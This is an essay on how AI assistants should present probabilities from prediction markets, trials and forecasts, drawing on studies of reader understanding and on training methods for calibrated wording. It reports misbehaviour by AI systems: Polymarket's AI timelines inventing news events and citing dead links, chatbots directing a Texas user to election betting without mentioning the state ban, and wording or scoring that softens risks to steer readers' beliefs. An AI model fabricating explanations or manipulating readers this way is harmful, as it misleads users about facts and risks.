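Qiu and Qiu fitted a correction to temperature contracts from December to May and tested it on contracts from July, but none of their three measures of accuracy improved significantly. This doesn't show that the bias had gone, because most contracts in each event were cheap and needed little correction. Betting against the July favourites would have returned 51% after fees, ignoring the spread, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 103%. So a correction could still help a user who asks about one expensive contract, but there is little evidence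 for how large it should be.

A corrected number is also harder for the user to check. Someone who sees 75% on Kalshi and 88% in ChatGPT could reasonably think ChatGPT made a mistake. The 88% is no longer the market's figure, and the assistant is partly responsible for the forecast.

For most questions, an assistant should give the market price and warn about any known bias in it, rather than correct the number without telling the user. It could write, "Kalshi traders are pricing this at 75 cents, which suggests a chance of about 75%. Political contracts at that price have paid out more than 75% of the time, so the real chance may be higher." If the user needs one number for a decision, the assistant can add a corrected estimate and label it as its own.

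The warning an assistant gives with a market price should depend on the market. For a price from the middle of a basketball game, the assistant needs to add little more than the time of the quote. Users couldn't learn from a general reminder that "markets can be wrong" whether the chance is more likely to be higher or lower than the price suggests, and they would probably stop reading the reminder if it appeared under every price.

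### What readers take a 70% chance to mean

An accurate probability can still leave a reader far too confident. In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), Nathaniel Rakich, a former editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, says people see a 70% chance and "round that up to a hundred".

Before Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 US presidential election, forecasts gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* reports that many people took this to mean she was certain to win.

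*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) used experiments to test how people respond to forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. The study found that these forecasts made people more certain about who would win, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Some of the experiments showed Americans forecasts for imaginary candidates. Messing explains in Good Authority that the two basic ways to present a forecast are as a candidate's chance of winning and as the candidate's likely share of the vote. Pew Research Center, which also describes the study, reports that a chance of winning can give the impression that a candidate will win more decisively.

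A chance of winning and a share of the vote are easy to confuse because both are percentages attached to a candidate. They can be very different. Suppose two candidates are running and a forecast of the vote share is typically off by about 3 percentage points (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3):

| Expected share of the vote | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 63% |
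| 52% | 75% |
| 53% | 84% |
| 55% | 95% |

A candidate with a 75% chance of winning may be heading for a narrow win of 52% to 48%. A reader who mistakes the chance for a vote share will expect a landslide. A reader can also make the opposite mistake, taking 55% in the polls for a 55% chance of winning and concluding that the race is almost even.

The finding about turnout deserves more caution than the finding about confusion. An experiment can show that a forecast makes people less inclined to vote under experimental conditions, but it can't show how many people a forecast keeps from voting in a real election, where they also hear from campaigns, friends and the news. Still, an assistant has a good reason to avoid making a close race sound decided.

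An assistant can explain an election market's price by giving the chance of each outcome and distinguishing those chances from vote share: "The market suggests a 75% chance that she wins and a 25% chance that she loses. That isn't her expected share of the vote, which could be close to 50%." If 25% sounds negligible to the user, the assistant can add that it is the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses.

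Correcting a political market price from 75% to 88% may bring it closer to the truth, but it also gives a reader who rounds up even more reason to think the election is over. An assistant that gives the corrected figure should also state the 12% chance of losing, which is at least as important as stating the 25% chance with the original price.

Participants in these experiments couldn't ask questions about the forecast. An assistant can correct a user who replies "so she's definitely going to win?", but it can't correct someone who glances at a match card or a search result and never replies.

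### Invented reasons for real price moves

People who see a market price often want to know why it changed. Polymarket uses AI to explain price changes in news timelines on its market pages, but some of the events in those timelines never happened.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 Polymarket markets with at least $1 million at stake (CJR, *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*, 2026). According to one entry, which cited the Associated Press, the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president in 2028. She had made no such announcement, and the link was dead. According to another entry six weeks later, a campaign fundraising shortfall had made the price of her contract fall by 40%. That entry also had a dead link to the Associated Press.

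The centre sent the Associated Press 353 web addresses from the timelines, and a spokesperson confirmed that none were real articles. These are a small share of the 65,000 entries, but they cover only one type of error involving one news agency. Other entries had real links with the wrong labels. One credited the Financial Times with reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but linked to a pro-Russian site. The actual Financial Times article said that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, so a user could easily have mistaken a possible deal for a finished one.

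The centre didn't estimate what share of all the entries were false, and it found that the errors were concentrated in election markets, so a user can't work out from its analysis how likely a random entry is to be wrong. The analysis shows that a citation isn't enough reason to trust an entry, because even a familiar logo may link to a missing page or a different publication.

The explanations were especially misleading because the price moves were real. A user could check the price chart, see a fall on the right day and take it as confirmation of the story, when the chart showed only that the price fell. Polymarket put a small warning on the timelines that they were experimental and AI-generated, but that doesn't help a reader tell the true entries from the invented ones.

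An assistant can make the same mistake when somebody asks, "Why did the odds drop?", because the question assumes there is a reason and a language model can easily produce one. The assistant should look for a report of relevant news that became public before the drop, then open the page to check that it supports the explanation. Even then, it should treat the connection as likely rather than certain, since one large trade or a change in how the site displays its price could also be responsible. If it finds nothing, it should say, "The price fell from 40 to 31 cents on Tuesday, but I couldn't find a clear reason."

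### Links to betting sites

An answer about odds can also become advice on where to bet. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI ten times each. The simulated user lived in Austin, wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the current odds and a place to bet.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market. In 37, it presented the market as a legal place to bet, sometimes with a warning that the law was unsettled. Texas prohibits betting on elections. All the chatbots said so when the researchers asked directly in a separate conversation, but fewer than half of the answers to the betting question mentioned it.

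Prediction markets operate under federal regulation, and courts disagree about whether that regulation overrides state gambling laws. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the Texas ban ordinarily remains in force until a court rules otherwise. An assistant doesn't have to settle the dispute, but it should mention the ban before it names a place to bet, because a user who doesn't know about it won't think to ask.

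The simulated user asked where to bet, so the test doesn't show that chatbots push gambling on people who want only a forecast. ChatGPT's World Cup cards avoided that risk by not linking to Kalshi, but readers then couldn't click through to check the price or the resolution rule. An assistant can avoid both problems by stating the exact event, the price and the time, and linking to the market only if the user asks for the source. Someone who asks "Who's going to win the Texas Senate race?" would then get the information they need without an invitation to bet.

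### Whether to quote markets at all

Some critics think news organisations, and presumably assistants too, should leave out market odds. G. Elliott Morris, who led FiveThirtyEight before it closed, told CJR that "absolutely no one has to be reporting this information". He objects to treating market prices as the true probabilities, and is giving the odds less prominence in his new forecasting project.

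Rakich points out that traders aren't a representative sample of the public. That would be a serious flaw in a poll, which tries to measure what the public thinks, but a forecast only has to be right about what will happen. An unrepresentative group of well-informed people could forecast an election better than a representative group of voters. The objection is stronger if the traders overlook the same things, for example because they mostly follow the same commentators.

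CJR also objects that nobody can audit why a market gives the price it does, whereas a journalist can examine a pollster's methods and funding. This is a weakness when a user wants reasons for the price, but it matters less when they want to know how reliable the price is, because researchers such as Le can check thousands of past prices against what happened.

Defenders have some evidence that markets are useful. Qiu and Qiu cite a study by Berg and colleagues in which election markets outperformed polls over long horizons. Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on gambling, argued in an interview with CJR that market odds deserve a place in journalism, with caveats, because they add real-time information to traditional forecasts. Markets also cover events that no pollster or forecasting model does, such as whether a particular minister will resign. An assistant that refuses to quote the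 market on such a question may have only its own guess to offer.

Each card that names Kalshi also introduces people to a company that wants them to trade. Neither OpenAI nor Kalshi has disclosed whether one paid the other, according to The Next Web. A company that is paid to show a market's odds should say so next to them, because the payment gives it a reason to show odds even when another source would serve the reader better.

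On balance, an assistant should be willing to quote a market price, along with any available polls or forecasting model, when somebody asks how likely an event is. The case for doing so is much weaker when nobody has asked for a forecast. A person who types "World Cup Wednesday" may only want to know when the match starts.

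## What a faithful explanation has to contain

A faithful explanation uses only true statements and leaves the reader believing what the source supports. For most probabilities, it needs seven pieces of information: the event, the reference class, the period, any condition, the number, its source and date, and how firm the number is. The table lists them for the heart drug and for a conditional contract on a recession.

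| | Risk of bleeding | Contract on a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A serious bleed | A recession, as the contract's rule defines it |
| Reference class | People like those in the trial | None, because next year happens only once |
| Period | Within a year | Next year |
| Condition | They take the drug | The central bank cuts interest rates |
| Number | 3 in 100, compared with 2 in 100 without the drug | 46 cents, or about 46% |
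| Source and date | A trial published in 2024 | Traders on a named exchange, at 3 p.m. today |
| Firmness | Few people over 75 took part | Buyers bid 44 cents and sellers ask 48 |

When there is no set of similar past events to base a probability on, the reader needs to know whose estimate the number is. An assistant should write "traders put the chance at about 46%" because "there's a 46% chance" sounds like a measurement.

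### What a short answer can leave out

A quick reply can cover six of the seven items in one sentence, leaving out only how firm the estimate is: "In a 2024 trial, about 3 in 100 people who took the drug had a serious bleed within a year."

An assistant can leave out an item the user already knows. Someone who asks about the chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow has supplied the event and the period, so the answer doesn't have to repeat them. It should still explain what the percentage is a share of, because many people get that wrong.

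The source and the firmness are usually the next things to cut. A user who wants a rough idea of how likely a side effect is doesn't need the name of the trial, and can ask for it later. But the time of a price matters a great deal during a football match, and firmness matters whenever a plausible correction to the number would change what the user does. The event, the reference class, the period and any condition should stay unless the user has already supplied them, because readers otherwise tend to fill them in themselves, often wrongly, without noticing that anything was missing.

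The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks, adjusts the amount of detail to the audience. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes three levels of audience, called entry, informed and technical, with more detail at each level. An assistant can add detail as a conversation goes on, but many people read only the first reply, so that reply should include any caveat that could change their decision.

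Including everything at once has drawbacks too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a model's answers to quiz questions were right. They saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

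Participants generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and they were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, inspired more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones inspired more than a nine-word statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The extra words didn't help anyone spot the wrong answers.

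The test itself may have caused some of the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to an assistant that is usually right would have overestimated their accuracy. This choice of questions is less likely to explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length. An assistant that surrounds "3 in 100" with three paragraphs about how the drug works may make the figure seem more reliable than the trial justifies.

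### Doubt about the number itself

The 3% comes from 60 bleeds among 2,000 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.8%. Three bleeds among 100 people would also give 3%, but the interval would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A reader who sees only "3%" can't tell how precise the estimate is.

A result of zero needs the same care. Suppose nobody in a trial of 300 people had a liver injury. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^300, which is still 5% when p is about 1%. So the trial can't rule out a risk of nearly 1 in 100, and "none of the 300 people in the trial had a liver injury" is a more faithful statement than "the drug doesn't harm the liver". (For any trial with no cases, dividing 3 by the number of people gives roughly the highest risk that the result is compatible with.)

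The difference between two risks is less certain than either risk alone. The drug raised the share of people who bled from 2% to 3%, and the usual margin of error for a difference like this is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

= 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.0097

That is about 0.97 percentage points, almost as large as the increase itself, so the drug may cause from almost no extra bleeds to about 2 extra per 100 people. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs this range more than the range around the 3%.

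A confidence interval accounts only for chance in who bled during the trial, not for differences between the participants, who were mostly in their fifties, and a user who is 82 and has bled before. This user's risk could easily lie outside the interval, so an assistant that gives only "2.3% to 3.8%" would make the risk look more certain than it is.

Hart and colleagues distinguish eight ways to express uncertainty, four of which don't use probabilities. A writer can state a conclusion without a caveat, name a source of doubt ("few people over 75 took part"), give the direction or size of the likely error ("your risk is probably higher") or report that the evidence is inconclusive. The other four range from a single probability to elaborate distributions. For the 82-year-old, the direction of the error is probably the most useful information the assistant can honestly give. It is also safer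 than a phrase such as "somewhat certain", because models are much worse at choosing words for certainty than words for likelihood.

When an assistant gives a probability for a one-off event, such as a 60% chance that a candidate wins, adding "give or take 15 points" is confusing because the 60% already expresses uncertainty about the result. But the estimate may still change soon. Suppose tomorrow's poll is equally likely to move it to 75% or 45%. Today's estimate is 60%, the average of the two, just as it would be if no poll were coming. An assistant could write, "I'd say 60% for now, but tomorrow's poll could change that a lot," so that a user who can wait a day before deciding knows it is worth waiting.

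Trevena and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence on whether admitting doubt makes people trust a number less, and it is thin. Confidence intervals had little effect on how large people thought a risk was, but they made patients more worried. Findings were limited and mixed on whether patients understood the intervals and whether the intervals made an estimate seem less credible. Outside medicine, many experiments have shown that people avoid choices with vague probabilities and view them more pessimistically, but most of those choices were hypothetical. Hart and colleagues also say that how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists is under-researched.

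Sometimes an explanation should lower trust, though. A reader who learns that a figure comes from only three bleeds should trust it less. Trust should fall for the less reliable answers, and Steyvers and colleagues have some evidence that it can. They selected responses in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model was less confident in. With those responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

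That result came from sorting responses the researchers had already collected, not from a new experiment with matched wording. It also concerns doubt about whether an answer is right, not doubt about a risk of 3%. Still, it counts against never admitting doubt and against attaching the same disclaimer to everything, because both leave readers no way to tell an assistant's weak answers from its strong ones.

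### Quoted probabilities and the assistant's own

An assistant has to say whether a probability is quoted from a trial or a market or is its own estimate, because readers can look up only a quoted figure. "The trial found 3%" and "I'd guess about 3%" contain the same number but give the reader very different reasons to believe it. The worst mistake is to present a guess as a finding, as in "studies show a risk of about 3%" when the assistant hasn't found any such study.

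Some figures combine a source's number with the assistant's own adjustment. If an assistant starts from the trial's 3% and doubles it to 6% for an 82-year-old with a history of bleeding, the answer should say that the 3% comes from the trial and that the doubling is the assistant's judgment. A doctor who disagrees with the doubling can then still use the 3%.

Poor forecasting is a much weaker reason than it was a few years ago for an assistant never to give its own estimates. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In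 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

These results don't show that a quick chat reply is as good as a professional's forecast. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the writer Scott Alexander, describes such bots as ordinary models with extra research software, which makes them slower and more expensive. There is less reason to trust an assistant that answers in two seconds without searching.

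In some cases, an assistant still has good reason to hold back its own estimate. If a market, poll or trial covers the question, its figure usually has a track record or a method that the user can examine, so the assistant should give that figure first. If the question is about the user's own body and the assistant lacks the facts a doctor would check, a precise guess could do real harm. But if someone asks about a local election with no polls or market, refusing to answer leaves them with their own estimate, which may well be worse than the assistant's.

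If the assistant can't find any polls on a candidate, it could write, "I'd put her chance of winning at about 60%. This is my own estimate, because I couldn't find any polls. She won narrowly last time, and her main opponent isn't running again." From the label "my own estimate", the user knows how to treat the number. With the reasons, they can correct it if, say, they know that a new opponent is popular. A round figure is better than "58.3%", which would suggest a calculation the assistant never made.

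### True sentences and true beliefs

Should an assistant aim to write true sentences, or to leave the reader with a true belief?

Holding an assistant responsible for whether its sentences are true, rather than for what readers believe, has practical advantages. Anyone can check a sentence against its source, but an assistant can only guess what a reader believes. It will often guess wrong because readers err in different directions. Many people overestimate the risk of side effects, but patients with a high fracture score often think their risk is low. An assistant responsible only for its sentences also has less room to manipulate readers.

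An explanation should leave the reader with true beliefs, but a true sentence can still mislead. A reader who learns only that a drug raises the risk of bleeding by 50% may conclude that half of all patients bleed. People ask questions to find something out, so an explanation that predictably leaves them with a false belief has failed.

The second argument is stronger, but it could also justify making a risk sound smaller when readers reliably overestimate it, so that their beliefs end up accurate. The assistant might write that a bleed is "very unlikely", or mention only the people who don't bleed. Defenders of this approach could point out that no wording is perfectly neutral, so an assistant might as well choose the wording that produces the most accurate belief.

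A simple example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the true risk of a side effect is 30%. Of 100 people who read a plain sentence about it, 50 correctly believe 30% and the other 50 believe 50%, so the average belief is 40%. Softer wording lowers everybody's estimate by 10 points:

| | Plain wording | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 readers believe | 30% | 20% |
| Other 50 readers believe | 50% | 40% |
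| Average belief | 40% | 30% |
| Readers who are right | 50 | 0 |

With the softer wording, the average of readers' estimates is exactly right even though every reader's estimate is wrong. A researcher who measured only the average would conclude that the wording worked.

Extra information can help the readers who need it without misleading the others. If the assistant adds that 70 in 100 people don't have the side effect, a reader who thought the risk was 50% has a reason to change their mind, while one who already thought it was 30% doesn't. The assistant can also say openly that people often think the side effect is more common than it is. Readers can then judge whether the correction applies to them, which they couldn't do if the explanation were slanted and they hadn't noticed.

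A known bias in how people interpret probabilities justifies adding true information, changing the format or warning about a common mistake, but not hiding part of the information or choosing a word because it understates the risk. An assistant that is unsure about its wording can ask whether it would be comfortable telling the user why it chose it. It could comfortably say "I gave both numbers so that you could see the whole group", but not "I made it sound smaller because I thought you'd overreact".

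### The exact figure or its meaning

Psychologists, notably Valerie Reyna, distinguish between the exact details of information and its gist, or essential meaning. For the heart drug, the exact details are 3% and 2%. The gist might be "a serious bleed is unlikely either way, but a bit more likely with the drug".

There is a good case for putting the gist first. Most people deciding about a drug want to know whether the risk is large or small and which option is safer. They don't calculate anything with a figure like 3%, and they may forget it by the next day. Someone who remembers "a bit more likely with the drug" is better prepared than someone who remembers "3%" but not what it measured.

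Trevena and colleagues add that unfamiliar numbers often mean nothing to patients without help, and that people tend not to use information that means nothing to them. In experiments they describe, adding labels such as "poor" or "excellent" to figures on the quality of care led people to use the figures more. The labels also led those who struggled with numbers to rely less on their mood, which was irrelevant to the decision.

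An explanation should include the exact figure so that people can judge for themselves what it means. "A bit more likely" is an interpretation, and a person who has nearly died from a bleed might disagree with it. The figure also lets people check the answer, show it to a doctor or compare it with the figure for another drug later. Numbers also seem to improve understanding. In the trials of decision aids that Trevena and colleagues cite, patients who received numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to understand their risks accurately as patients who didn't.

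An assistant should include the figure even in a short answer, because it rarely knows what level of risk would change the user's mind. Someone who would take a drug at any risk of bleeding below 10% needs to know only that the risk is well below 10%, but someone who would refuse it at anything above 2.5% needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 3%.

The assistant can then draw the gist from the figures instead of its own opinion. Describing the difference between 2% and 3% as "one extra person in every 100" gives users a practical meaning without making them rely on the assistant's idea of "a small increase". A graph can also help, since graphs are sometimes better for showing the overall pattern, while numbers are better for precise values. People who find graphs difficult may do better with the numbers alone.

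### "Should I worry?"

When a user asks whether to worry about a 3% risk, the cautious response is to compare it with other risks and leave the judgement to them. How much a harm matters depends on the person, as it did for a singer whose breast cancer drug could deepen her voice. A verdict can also sway people. Trevena and colleagues describe a study in which calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's perceived risk and intentions more than the numerical result alone did, and they warn that it is often unclear whether such changes are appropriate.

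OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest version, in which OpenAI writes that a model that decides for itself what a person "really" wants undermines people's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

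But a person who asks "Should I worry?" wants a judgement, and a list of statistics can feel like a refusal to answer. A friend with medical training would give an opinion. The people who find numbers hardest would get the least from a bare comparison, and they may have nobody else to ask. In some cases, the answer is obvious. If a user on the heart drug is vomiting blood, it would be dangerous for an assistant to compare the risk with other risks and leave the user to decide.

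The choice of comparison also affects how large a risk seems. An American driver has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an accident over 50 years, on the 1970s estimate, which makes a 3% risk of a serious bleed in one year sound terrifying. But most serious bleeds aren't fatal, so this compares different harms over different periods. The same 3% looks modest next to the 2% chance of a bleed without the drug. This comparison is fairer because the outcome, the period and the kind of person are the same. For decisions about screening and prevention, Trevena and colleagues suggest giving the chance of dying from the disease over the next ten years alongside the chances of dying from other major causes and from any cause.

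"Should I worry?" is several questions, and an assistant can judge some of them. One is whether the user needs to act now, which the assistant should answer directly, for example by telling the user to call a doctor or get emergency help. Another is whether the risk is unusually high, which the assistant can settle with a fair comparison.

Whether the drug is worth the risk depends on the user's values, but the assistant can still explain the trade-off. Among 1,000 people who take the drug for a year, about one fewer has a fatal heart attack and about ten more have a serious bleed. Considering only those two outcomes, the drug is worth taking for anyone who thinks a fatal heart attack is more than ten times as bad as a serious bleed. An assistant could write, "Many people would accept that trade. If you've had a bad bleed before, you might not." This is more helpful than "don't worry" or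 "only you can decide".

### What developers have published

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear directly on probabilities. One is honesty and transparency, which requires a model to tell the truth about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other is facilitating human agency, which means helping people better understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them.

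The value of honesty supports labelling the assistant's own estimates and admitting when it isn't sure of a source. But the uncertainty it mentions is the model's own, and much of what a reader needs is information about the world. An assistant could be fully open about its confidence and still write "3%" without "within a year". The value of agency comes closer to covering that omission, because a user who mistakes a 3% one-year risk for a lifetime risk can't make an informed choice. Agency is so broad, though, that a developer would still need something like the seven items to check whether an answer respects it.

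In the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published in February 2025, "Do not lie" was a rule that users could override only explicitly, while "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier post on Mowshowitz's blog. Context alone can override a guideline, and OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has revised the document several times since then.

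A model could take "just give me the number" as permission to leave out all doubt. That is reasonable for tomorrow's rain, but much less so when the number comes from a trial that included few people like the user. The user probably wanted a short answer, but not one that left out something that would change their mind.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report a smaller revision in the August 2026 version, which clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This helps when, for example, a user multiplies a 3% annual risk by ten and asks, "Why is my risk 30% over ten years?" The assistant needs to correct the 30% before explaining anything.

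Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks this contrast has probably widened. A tester can check an answer against a rule such as "always state the period". A model with good character might notice an omission that nobody wrote a rule for, such as leaving out a user's earlier bleed. But good character alone isn't enough, since many honest doctors have given unclear statistics.

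Mowshowitz also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several reasons all support the same answer, so the examples teach a model little about difficult cases. "Should I worry about 3%?" would be a better example, because honesty, care and respect for the user's choice could each lead to a different reply.

AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some improvement was to be expected because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The percentages cover every kind of rule, so they don't measure how often a model explains a probability well.

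### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a user writes that they are 82, had a stomach bleed a few years ago and have just started the heart drug. Their doctor mentioned a 3% chance of a serious bleed, and they want to know whether to worry. A poor answer might be:

> A serious bleed is an uncommon side effect. The drug halves your risk of a fatal heart attack and raises your risk of bleeding by only one percentage point, so there's no need to worry. I'm 95% confident in this, but AI can make mistakes.

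Most of these statements are defensible on their own. A better answer would be:

> The 3% matches a 2024 trial. About 3 in 100 people who took the drug had a serious bleed within a year, and 97 didn't. Without the drug, about 2 in 100 had one. Most of those people were in their fifties. Your risk is probably higher because of your age and your earlier bleed, but I don't have a reliable figure for someone like you. For every 1,000 people who take the drug for a year, about 1 fewer has a fatal heart attack and about 10 more have a serious bleed, though that 10 could be anywhere from almost none to 20. It's worth calling your doctor soon to ask whether the 3% takes your earlier bleed into account, and you shouldn't stop taking the drug before you've talked. Vomiting blood or having black stools needs emergency help straight away.

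The new answer replaces "uncommon" with a count, because people on average take that word to mean about 18%, while on a European drug label it means less than 1%. It names the group and the period, so the user can't mistake 3% for a lifetime risk or a prediction about them. It also gives the risk for people not taking the drug and the number of people who don't bleed, since stating both sides makes the wording less likely to sway the user.

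The poor answer described the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms, which made the drug look better than it is. The new answer counts both among the same 1,000 people. It also gives the range for the extra bleeds, because the user might feel differently about 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 people than about 20.

The revised answer omits "I'm 95% confident" because the user could easily read it as a 95% chance of not bleeding. It also omits the general warning about AI, which didn't tell the user which part of the answer to doubt. Instead, it includes the specific weakness of the evidence, that the trial mostly involved much younger people, and the direction in which this probably misleads.

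The rewritten answer is about three times as long as the original, which could make it more persuasive than it should be. If the user wanted a shorter answer, the assistant could cut the second paragraph and offer to explain the benefits later. It should keep the warning that the user's risk is probably higher than 3% and the advice to call the doctor.

"There's no need to worry" was the most harmful sentence, because this user has a good reason to check. The new answer judges what they should do next, which is the part of the question an assistant can answer from the facts it has, without telling them how to feel about the risk.

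## Training assistants to explain probabilities

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach an assistant to write explanations like the better one about the heart drug. The model writes many practice answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program checked only whether each sentence was true, it would miss many distortions, so some researchers have scored answers by what a reader believes afterwards.

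### Scoring the reader's belief

Let p be the probability that the source supports and q the probability that a reader infers from the explanation. Later, the event either happens (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0). The Brier score is the squared error, (q − x)², so lower is better. Because the event happens with probability p, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

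The term p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the event is, so wording can't change it. The other term, (q − p)², measures distortion and is zero only if the reader infers exactly p.

For a risk of 30%, p(1 − p) is 0.21. If the assistant uses a vague phrase that the reader takes to mean 50%, the distortion adds 0.20², or 0.04. If it writes "3 in 10" and the reader takes that to mean 32%, the distortion adds 0.0004, a hundredth as much.

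A developer who knows p can score the distortion directly, without waiting for the outcome, which makes training much less noisy. If explanations were scored against single outcomes, the vague phrase would score higher whenever the event happened, because 50% is closer to 100% than 32% is. The worse explanation would therefore get the better score 30% of the time.

Squared error is a weak guide for rare risks, though. The main alternative is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what actually happened. The table shows how much each misreading adds to the expected score:

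| True probability | Reader's belief | Added squared error | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Squared error penalises a hundredfold overestimate of a side effect's probability only a quarter as much as reading 30% as 50%. Log loss penalises the overestimate slightly more than the 30% misreading, and it penalises dismissing a real 10% risk the most of the three. But log loss becomes infinite if a reader puts the chance at zero and the event happens, so a developer would have to cap it.

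Either score can also reward slanted wording. In the earlier example of a 30% side effect, the plain sentence left half the readers 20 points too high, while the softer one left everybody 10 points off. The average squared distortion is 0.02 for the plain sentence and 0.01 for the softer one, so training on that score would favour the softer one. An answer that added information to correct the mistaken half without misleading the rest would score zero, which is better than either. But training might not produce such an answer, so the developer should also reject answers that hide or soften part of the result.

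### Learning from a simulated reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of rewarding a model for its readers' forecasts. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a commercial model merged them into one that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer to a question and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would express much more confidence in the first. The researchers then trained the small model to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

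In the next stage, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer a related trivia question by assigning a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. The simulated reader was a pair of neural networks, because having people read every training paragraph would have been slow and expensive.

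Human readers also made much better calibrated forecasts with the trained model's text than with text from versions trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies, a task the model hadn't been trained on. In one biography, the model assigned 75% confidence to the claim that an engineer had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren.

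*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simpler listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. A model answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. The listener, another language model, judged how convincing each response sounded with the answer blanked out, so that it couldn't rely on its own knowledge. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked lowest.

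In a test with five people, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17 after training, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The effect is large, but the test was very small. The share of trivia questions the model declined to answer also rose, from 0.8% to 25%. The trained model could be rude when it was confident. For example, it added "Duh" to its correct answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

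### Matching words to the model's confidence

Other methods don't need a reader. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times. They measured its confidence in an answer by how many of its other answers were compatible with it. For example, if about 60% were, they added "likely" to the answer. They trained the model on these edited answers so it would learn to add the right word without answering ten times first.

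Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the wording always matches the model's confidence and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The untrained model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty.

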